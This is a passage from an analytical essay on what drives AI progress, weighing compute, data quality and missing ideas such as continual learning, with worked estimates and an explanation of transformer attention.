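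Aschenbrenner also thought test-time compute could bring large gains. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens of reasoning effectively, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be like months. In an earlier experiment with the board game Hex, about 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, four orders of magnitude more thinking would be equivalent to about three more of pre-training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He suggested that a little reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan and correct its own errors. OpenAI released o1 three months later. His forecast holds up well, even allowing for what he might have known as a former OpenAI employee.

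Patel presented the unhobbling view to Erdil and Besiroglu. He said that turning a pre-trained model into a chatbot took about 1% more compute and that reasoning training also took a small fraction of the total, and he asked why long-term agency shouldn't take similarly little compute.

Besiroglu answered that reasoning looks simple only to someone who already has the "huge stack of technology" built in the preceding years. Developers needed the pre-trained models, text and hardware that were missing in 2015. They also needed to make models run much faster, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write many long attempts and few customers would wait for an answer that arrives at a couple of tokens a second. Besiroglu thought agency might look just as simple in hindsight, after years of similar preparation.

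This is a good objection to measuring what an idea required by its last step, but it doesn't settle whether the preparation for agency still lay ahead in 2025. Patel responded that researchers in 2015 had nothing to build on, whereas now they have a general pre-trained model. Erdil answered with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learned its games without any human examples. It too had looked like the start of something general, but when people tried to apply the approach to mathematics, it didn't work very well. The comparison is limited because AlphaZero could play only its games, while language models already had some skill at a wide range of tasks when Erdil spoke.

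Results from 2026 show that changes outside the model can still improve performance considerably. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026*, a summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual report, describes a test on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The model GLM-5.1's score rose from 52.5% to 65.5% when testers changed its tools, context and feedback but not its parameters. An analyst in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also came to expect more from straightforward scaffolding improvements on very large tasks. Both cases concern software, which models could already write, so they are better evidence that unhobbling improves existing abilities than that it creates new ones.

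Agency is the better test, because Erdil told Barnett that AI would probably gain some other ability first. Compute has grown little since then. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) reports New York Times figures showing that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with nearly 10^27 operations. That is about twice Grok 4's total, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives a margin of tenfold either way even for estimates it rates "likely". But even if Grok 4's figure were ten times too high and Astra's ten times too low, compute would have grown by only 2.3 orders of magnitude.

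If today's agents count as a new ability, it took far less additional compute than the average of three orders of magnitude. At Besiroglu's rate, the chance of a new ability within 0.3 orders of magnitude is only about 10%, so this would favour Aschenbrenner. But people disagree about whether agents count. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting. Models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and researchers are trying to measure how badly through experiments such as a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

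## The view that better data did most of the work

Jack Morris lists almost the same breakthroughs as Scott Alexander but gives the credit to data. In a 2025 essay, which Freethink reprinted, he argues that each breakthrough let developers train models on a kind of data that nobody had used at scale before.

| Advance | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks (AlexNet, 2012) | ImageNet, a large database of labelled images |
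| The transformer (2017) | The text of the web |
| RLHF (2022) | People's judgements of which answers are good |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that can check a model's output |

Morris suspects that the methods in the left-hand column were replaceable. If Google had never invented the transformer, he writes, LSTMs or some other design might have learned from the web instead. He expects the next big advance to come from new data too, perhaps from video or from robots' cameras and sensors.

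His main evidence comes from researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a modern relative of the recurrent network, in hundreds of ways. The final model performed about as well as the original transformer trained on the same data. Morris sees this as a hint that there is an upper limit on what any method can learn from a given dataset.

One match between two designs is weak evidence of a limit, since both could have been well short of it. It also doesn't show that another design could have replaced the transformer for long texts, on which the LSTMs in Kaplan and colleagues' comparison fell behind. In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, a company that develops open models, explains why state-space models have a similar weakness. Unlike LSTMs, they can process a text in parallel, but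 their memory is still a fixed size. Developers therefore combine them with attention rather than replacing it.

### Data progress under another name

Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains much of recent progress. Forecasters often divide progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which means whatever compute doesn't explain. Millidge would count data separately, and he argues that it makes up a large part of the remainder.

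Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3. The two have practically the same design and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes this almost entirely to its training data, which is larger and much closer to the skills benchmarks measure. He also thinks a model of GPT-4's size would do substantially worse on every benchmark if it were trained on the same amount of data as GPT-4, but of the kind used for GPT-3. Nobody has released such a model, so it is easy to mistake the effect of better data for the effect of size.

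Millidge likens this to the Flynn effect, the rise in people's IQ scores over the generations. Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no one tests for that. He also points to spending on labelled data, since Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell it, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies as far as he could tell.

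Anson Ho of Epoch AI largely agrees, partly because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. But he isn't sure better data can account for the measured progress, because some studies that try to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on other models' outputs still find very fast progress.

Millidge allowed for exceptions, above all reinforcement learning on checkable answers, though he noted that it too depends heavily on data. He admitted that he had no detailed evidence, and proposed getting some by training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same compute every time.

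### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new text

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a larger version of that experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public collection of text. A recipe includes the network design, optimizer, initial parameter values and training settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han trained models using combinations of recipe and text, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

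OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens and resembles the Reddit-linked web pages that OpenAI used for GPT-2. UltraFineWeb comes from far larger web scrapes, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which documents would improve a model.

Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Comparing loss on one fixed text would have been unfair because the models were trained on different kinds of text. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random starting points.

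At 10^19 FLOP, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and improvements in model recipes gave 3.7. That is about 51% a year from data and 24% a year from model recipes. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which attributes about two thirds of the combined gain to data.

The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Patel and Han fitted a formula in which each recipe and each collection adds a fixed number of points to the score, and it explained 88% of the variance. A better recipe therefore helped about as much on old text as on new. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, adding their points means multiplying their compute gains, so the 2025 recipe and the 2025 data together would be worth about 44 times the compute. The other 12% may be noise or may come from recipes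 that suit particular data.

Steven Byrnes had guessed at a similar split that February, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He looked at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggested that this saving combined factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better data, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for more efficient use of the chips. His guess is only weak support, because he chose the factors to multiply to 600 and has never trained a language model.

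Patel and Han held compute fixed and divided up the rest of the progress, so their result, even if it is correct, doesn't mean that data mattered more than compute. Training compute grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025, far more than the 12-fold gain from data.

### What the experiment leaves out

GPT-2 and every later recipe in the experiment use a transformer, so the 3.7 figure measures refinements such as better optimizers, activation functions and ways of encoding a word's position. To measure the value of the transformer itself, Patel and Han would have needed to include an older design such as the LSTM. If anything, the low figure supports the claim that there were only two breakthroughs, because six years of published changes to the transformer were worth less than a fourfold increase in compute at this scale.

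The experiment also stops at the end of pre-training, so it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

The experiment also doesn't cover 2026. OpenAI has published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The loss figures alone don't show how much of the faster fall came from compute, data or model design, so the split that Patel and Han found may already be out of date.

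### Good data or preparation for the test

The choice of benchmarks matters because text that is good for one purpose can be useless for another. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a team at Apple trained more than 500 models to test the effect of choosing web documents for their similarity to benchmark questions. The team used only the benchmarks' practice questions and removed overlaps with the test questions. This selection gave a compute-equivalent gain of 2.1 over a strong filtered dataset and 4.7 over unfiltered text. The models improved on the targeted benchmarks but lost some of their broader abilities. However, when the team targeted 39 other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten. So the benefit of "better" data is partly preparation for the test and partly general improvement. Patel and Han's 12.0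 probably includes both, since data curators commonly judge their choices by benchmark scores. The team also found that larger models need less filtering, with the best share of documents to keep rising from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to a projected 30% at 10^23.

### Would the split hold for larger models?

Patel and Han suspect that their figure for data is too high for large models. A small model has limited capacity and does badly if junk fills it, while a large one can absorb almost anything. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) provide the best test of this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, applied five different filters, and trained models of several sizes for many passes on each version. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered text than with four of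 the five filters. But models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

Filtering still has value at today's scale, though it may well matter less as models grow. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all of Common Crawl would beat a standard filter only at about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds no clear link between compute and the best amount of filtering, and attributes the Apple team's trend to extrapolation.

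The experiment may also understate the value of data. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 FLOP calls for a model with about 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText can supply. The 12.0 would then mainly reflect the quality of the newer text and hardly its quantity. At Grok 4's budget, the same ratio calls for about 41 trillion tokens, so a developer using OpenWebText would have to repeat it some 4,500 times. Earlier research cited by Mohri and colleagues found diminishing returns after about four passes.

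The figure for models could be too low for similar reasons. Patel and Han argue that model research mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, and that saving compute was secondary. As networks grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory. Millidge's example is QK norm, which stops certain numbers inside the attention mechanism from growing too large. It has little effect on the loss of small models but is vital for training large ones, so an experiment at 10^19 FLOP would show almost none of its benefit.

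Patel and Han also name hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) as a source of uncertainty. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), differences between designs can nearly disappear when researchers carefully tune models with 1.3 billion parameters and train them on 100 billion tokens. Such a run takes nearly 80 times Patel and Han's largest compute budget. *Physics of Language Models* also argues that stronger data makes it easier to tell designs apart. If so, data and design are less independent than they looked in the smaller experiment. The ratio of about three to one applies to small transformers on easy tests and could be wrong in either direction, so the safest conclusion is that data was a major source of progress in pre-training.

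### Text written by other models

Developers can also use models to produce data. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. This gain of more than 30-fold in training compute excludes the compute used to train BERT, the teacher. Training both models took about 103% of BERT's compute.

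Distillation is still very useful when the teacher model already exists, and Byrnes thinks it is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. It explains less of the progress at the frontier, where there may be no better model to copy.

Synthetic data is a broader category that includes any training text a model writes. Developers want more of it because good web text is running short. Mohri and colleagues note that one heavily filtered version of Common Crawl has about 3.8 trillion tokens, while a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion under Chinchilla's ratio. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can fill the gap. If it can't, they write, the main driver of progress in pre-training will stall.

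Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to find out when synthetic text helps. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages, either in clear encyclopaedic prose or as questions and answers. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster, and training on invented textbooks alone was worse. Using a larger model to do the rewriting didn't reliably help, which suggests that the benefit came from how the text presented its content and not from the rewriting model's knowledge.

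*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports up to 7.7 times faster training than on open web data, but only 2.7 times faster than on an earlier synthetic dataset. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text as their baseline, so a good filter might have achieved some of the same gain. They also found that synthetic data helped larger models less, and they tested no model with more than 3 billion parameters. Synthetic data can extend the supply of text, but these experiments don't show by how much for the largest models.

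### Is a new source of data different from a new idea?

For the three advances since 2016, Morris's sources of data are older than the methods he pairs them with. The web was full of text before 2017, programmers had used compilers for decades, and people could always have said which of two answers they preferred, but developers lacked a way to learn from these sources at scale. Saying that reasoning models opened up verifiers as a source of data is another way of saying that a new idea made more reinforcement learning worthwhile. ImageNet fits Morris's argument better because researchers had to build it, but it predates 2016.

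With RLHF and reasoning models, the data also depends on the model, which writes the answers that people compare or programs check. Millidge makes this point about reinforcement learning, arguing that it began to work partly because language models had become good enough to succeed at some of the tasks and learn from those successes.

Morris's claim that another method would have done as well makes his account a real rival. If he is right, an LSTM trained on modern web text should come close to a transformer trained with the same compute, and the gap shouldn't widen as compute grows. Patel and Han's finding that data and recipes are mostly independent doesn't test this, since it covers only transformers. Kaplan's comparison counts against Morris, because the LSTMs made less use of the longer passages even though both designs had the same text.

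Millidge's argument is stronger. It mainly concerns the years between the breakthroughs, when developers kept the transformer and changed its training data. A 12.0-fold gain exceeds the tenfold threshold for a major breakthrough, but it is the total of six years of better scraping, cleaning and selection, not the result of a single idea. The argument is therefore compatible with the claim that there were only two breakthroughs, provided that "refinement" includes a great deal of work on data.

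Millidge reasoned that if companies have to pay experts to demonstrate so many skills one by one, their models probably still lack the core ability to learn that a general intelligence would need.

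## The view that an essential idea is still missing

Several of the people who built today's systems also think an essential ability is missing. They disagree about which one, and about whether developers can add it to a language model or will need to replace the model with something else.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company without products. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI had an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now back to research, "just with big computers". He said pre-training had given companies a low-risk way to invest, because they knew that more data and compute would produce a better model. But data is finite, and Sutskever didn't believe that 100 times more scale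 would transform everything. Epoch AI's projection for 2030 is about 400 times Grok 4's compute, so the rest of the decade might bring roughly the growth he was describing.

Sutskever thinks the most fundamental problem is that models generalize far worse than people, so what they learn on one task helps them less on another. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He suspects that companies unintentionally make the problem worse by basing their reinforcement learning tasks on the benchmarks they want to do well on.

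Sutskever also talked about value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until its final answer is graded. With a value function, it could learn as soon as an approach began to look hopeless. A teenager learning to drive can tell from the start how well they are doing. But Sutskever said that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly, so this isn't the missing idea. He has opinions about what is, but he wouldn't share them because of competition between companies.

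Sutskever soon clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). In July 2026, SSI made a deal with the chip maker Nvidia for about ten times more compute, and Sutskever said it had research "worthy of scaling up". Nvidia invested after seeing some of that research, though it also profits when SSI uses its chips. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted that SSI had not yet released a notable model or paper. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

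### Adding to language models or replacing them

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects additions. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may need one or two more big breakthroughs. His candidates were:

- continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience after deployment, without a new training run
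- better memory, and a more efficient use of the context window (the text a model can take into account at once), so that it stores only what is important
- better long-term reasoning and planning

Hassabis thought scaling alone might supply these, but said that, if pushed, he would probably bet on needing new ideas. He was sure that large models would be a key component of AGI and was unsure only whether they would be the whole of it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks the question of how far text models can go is settled. "It is going to go to AGI," he said in Big Technology's *Doubling Down on Text Models, The Superapp Plan, Codex’s Potential*.

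Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, but by AGI he meant a system that could invent something like general relativity or a new genre of art, and that also had physical skills. He said that solving existing conjectures would not be enough, no matter how many of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems a system solved. Broad automation, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do at a computer, requires much less and could come sooner than his forecast for AGI.

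Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to replace language models with a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change and what its own actions will do. According to Hassabis, LeCun thinks language models are a dead end. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a machine that would learn to make these predictions largely by observation and choose actions by comparing their predicted results. Hassabis also wants world models, for robots and for plans that extend over years. He regards DeepMind's video generator as a step towards one, because realistic video requires some grasp of how liquids and objects behave. LeCun's design, by contrast, predicts abstract features of a scene and ignores most of the visual detail.

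Supporters of the compute view often cite Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but Sutton himself says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (October 2026), they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always be an approximation and need constant updating. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it trains on something new. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units in the network. He and Javed aim to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and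 runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

This is less of a reversal than it seems, because *The Bitter Lesson* favoured learning over built-in human knowledge, and one can see training a model on human writing as building that knowledge in.

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's chain-of-thought reasoning models, including o1 and o3, complains that a model has no good way to update its knowledge when it fails at something. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* quotes him as saying that he wouldn't call a system AGI unless it could "get unstuck" on a hard problem. Reinforcement learning does change a model after a failure, but only during training, and it teaches the model little if every attempt fails. When Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026, he thought AGI, with continual learning at its centre, could arrive by 2029,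 The Decoder reported. He has since founded a laboratory, Core Automation, which is looking for learning algorithms beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and for designs that scale better than the transformer, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

Sutskever, Sutton and Tworek have all founded companies to find the missing idea, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell models built on the existing ones, so all of them have a stake in the answer. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people from the wider field, most of them academics, for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That result predates most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. It also combines very different opinions, since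 someone who expected one more breakthrough, as Hassabis does, could have given the same answer as someone who thought language models were a dead end.

### How much more data models need than people

The main evidence that something is missing is that models need far more data than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years with 16 waking hours a day, that comes to some 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", but that holds only near the top of the range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's 200 million, and a million times would be 200 trillion.

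A similar gap exists in physical skills. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that those hours and the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience of the physical world together amount to a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

One of three objections Patel considers is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. He accepts that counting all of this would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, leaving a gap of about 100-fold to 10,000-fold. But he argues that sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent, since blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This shows only that people can do without any one sense, whereas a model that learns only from text is closer to lacking all of them.

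Another objection is that evolution already did the equivalent of pre-training for humans. Dario Amodei offered a version of this in a February 2026 interview defending his "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis. He told Patel that a language model starts from random numbers, whereas a brain starts with its regions already connected to its senses and muscles. He therefore places pre-training somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime. He agreed that the difference in sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs) was a puzzle, but guessed that it probably didn't matter.

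Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold a pre-trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. (At two bits for each of its three billion letters, the genome is under one gigabyte, which strengthens his argument.) He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and objectives for learning, and that most of the learning happens within a lifetime. Sutskever similarly argues that evolution may have prepared us for seeing and moving, which our ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years, but hardly for mathematics or programming. If people learn those quickly too, they probably just have a better method of learning.

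Neither reply rules out evolution as the explanation. A good learning method could fit in a small genome, and evolution might have taken a very long time to produce it. But in that case, evolution produced something that AI developers still lack, which is Sutskever's claim.

The remaining objection is that larger models learn more from each example, so perhaps models only need to grow. Patel estimates that a frontier model has roughly 5 trillion parameters. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times as large.

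The Chinchilla formula has separate penalties for finite model size and finite data, so making a model larger can reduce the data it needs only up to a point. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, *A*/*N*^α, so it could reach the same loss with a larger data penalty, *B*/*D*^β. When compute is divided optimally between model size and data, the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty. Removing the size penalty lets the data penalty grow by a factor of 1 + β/α, which means the data can shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). That factor is about 7 if both exponents are 0.35, and about 8.5 with the 0.34 and 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published. Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

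The limit is higher for models trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, as many now are. With both exponents at 0.35, an infinitely large model could match one trained on ten times the recommended text while using about 29 times less. The formula also assumes fresh text, so it leaves out any gain from training on the same text several times. A factor of 29 is far below 50,000 but not so far from 100, the lowest estimate of the gap when sensory data count. Patel's conclusion is therefore well supported if words are the right measure of what a person learns from, but less so if sensory data should count too.

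Patel thinks AI could automate common tasks despite the gap. A company can train a model very inefficiently and still make money, because it trains the model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. The gap matters for tasks that nobody can collect data on beforehand. The share of office work made up of such tasks depends on both the jobs and the AI.

### Why build training environments?

Patel's other argument, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), is based on what AI companies are buying. They pay suppliers to build training environments, in which a model practises tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel and is scored by a program or against a rubric. Patel argues that there is no point in teaching models each piece of software in advance if they will soon be able to learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. The companies'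 heavy spending on teaching in advance suggests that they expect models to remain poor at learning on the job.

One answer is that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. A person can learn such things from an explanation and some practice, and a job contains hundreds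 of them.

Others answer that the companies only need to train an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn as people do. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint slides, so this plan can't explain all the environments. Tworek seems more hopeful, because Core Automation plans to start by automating its own research.

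Amodei disagreed that the environments are there to teach particular skills. He told Patel that Anthropic wants a wide range of tasks so that the model will generalize beyond them. He compared this to pre-training, which never aimed to cover every possible sentence. As an example, he described an early model that was given a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen and continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the data. He said Anthropic already saw substantial generalization from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no figures.

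Even without Amodei's answer, the spending is weak evidence about what companies expect. A company that expected continual learning in two years would still have reason to buy an environment today, because the purchase may pay for itself in the next model. The argument works better as a description of models at the end of 2025, when training them for a task worked more reliably than explaining the task to them.

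### Learning within a long context

Amodei's main reply is that models can already learn a good deal on the job without any change to their parameters. If a user puts examples, documents or corrections into the context window, the model adapts to them. He calls this a little weaker and more short-term than how people learn at work. But he thinks a context of a million tokens would take him days or weeks to read.

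Patel's own figures suggest that this could go quite far. He asked when an AI would match a video editor who had spent six months learning his tastes and his audience's. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. At 2,000 words an hour, that is two million words, which would fit in a context window only a few times larger than a million tokens. But this estimate leaves out pictures and sound, which make up most of a video editor's work.

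A long window is also useful only if the model uses its contents well. Patel said people had noticed models getting worse as their contexts filled up, and that windows had hardly grown in about two years. Amodei considered this an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer contexts and find room on their chips for the data a model stores about everything in its window.

Coding is Amodei's best example. A new programmer may need six months to learn a company's code, while a model can read it into its context. He said that lack of experience at the company was not a top complaint about Anthropic's coding agent. Patel replied that coding is a special case because the codebase serves as an external memory, and that he didn't know how many other jobs had anything like it.

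None of this is continual learning in the strict sense, because nothing lasts after the context is cleared unless someone has saved notes. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that ideally experience would change the model itself, but that nobody had yet worked out how to do that. Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but thought most of the economic value could come without it. Two months earlier, Patel had predicted that companies would release something called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level could take another 5 to 10 years. The two forecasts are partly about different things, since a first working version could fulfill Amodei's forecast and still be well short of the human level Patel had in mind.

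### How long a new idea might take

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that even if an idea is missing, the wait for it may be short. He treats the history of AI as an evolutionary tree and asks how far back AGI would branch off from language models. On LeCun's view, AGI may still use deep learning but won't be a language model. It would then need an advance about as large as the transformer. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate a 25% chance of such an advance within three more years.

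One way to derive it is to assume that today is a random moment in the interval between two such advances. The share of the interval that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If *t* years have passed, the next advance comes within *x* more years when that share is at least *t*/(*t* + *x*), which has probability *x*/(*t* + *x*). If nine years have passed, the chance of an advance within the next three is therefore 3/12. The answer depends on which advance one counts as the most recent.

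| Last comparable advance | Years since, in 2026 | Chance of another within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| RLHF (2022) | 4 | 43% | 71% |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% |

If chain-of-thought ranks with the transformer, as the two-breakthrough claim holds, this rule gives a 60% chance of another such advance within three years. That is hard to believe, and the problem is the method, which uses only the date of the last advance. One day after a breakthrough, it would give an 88% chance of another within a week.

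Estimates based on how often advances have arrived are less erratic. If advances come at random at a constant rate, one in the ten years since 2016 implies a 26% chance of another within three years, and two imply a 45% chance.

Alexander's list of landmarks shows how far off the rule can be. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would also have given a 25% chance of the next landmark within three years, but modern deep learning took 34. Alexander believes progress is now likely to be faster than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI will add to their efforts. The last three gaps between landmarks on his list were seven, five and two years, which fits that belief, though he chose the landmarks himself.

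A bigger problem is that the next large advance may not supply the missing idea. Reasoning models were a large advance, yet Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in the last few years. More than one idea may also be missing. At a rate of one advance per decade, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 63%, but the chance of at least two is 26%. These are the chances of finding one or two missing ideas only if every advance supplies one.

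## How much the transformer was worth

Scott Alexander's forecast is about an advance as large as the transformer, and the two-breakthrough claim ranks chain-of-thought beside the transformer. Both comparisons depend on how large an advance the transformer was. Estimates of its compute-equivalent gain range from about 7x to 350x, mainly because researchers disagree about whether the gain changes as compute grows.

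### How attention works

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token in a text: a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key represents the kind of information the token can supply, and the value is the information itself. Training sets the parameters that produce all three. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, combined them in this formula:

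Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the length of each query and key. For a single token, the formula amounts to four steps:

1. Compare the token's query with each key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. A better match gives a higher score.
2. Divide each score by √*d*. Longer lists produce larger scores, which would put nearly all the weight on one token and make training difficult.
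3. Apply softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. This gives positive weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply each value by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose a model is given "Mary lost her" and has to predict the next word. In this invented example, *d* is 4 and the query for "her" is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "Mary", (1, −1, 1, −1) for "lost" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "her".

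| Token | Score | Score divided by √4 | *e* to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| lost | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| her | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The layer's output for "her" is therefore two thirds the value of "Mary", and it would be the same if the two words were hundreds of tokens apart. The original transformer did this calculation eight times in each layer with different parameters, so it could pick out several relationships at once. The formula ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a numerical code for each token's position.

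### Why the transformer suited GPUs

An LSTM must process words in order, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many processors are available. A transformer layer can process all the words in parallel, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text.

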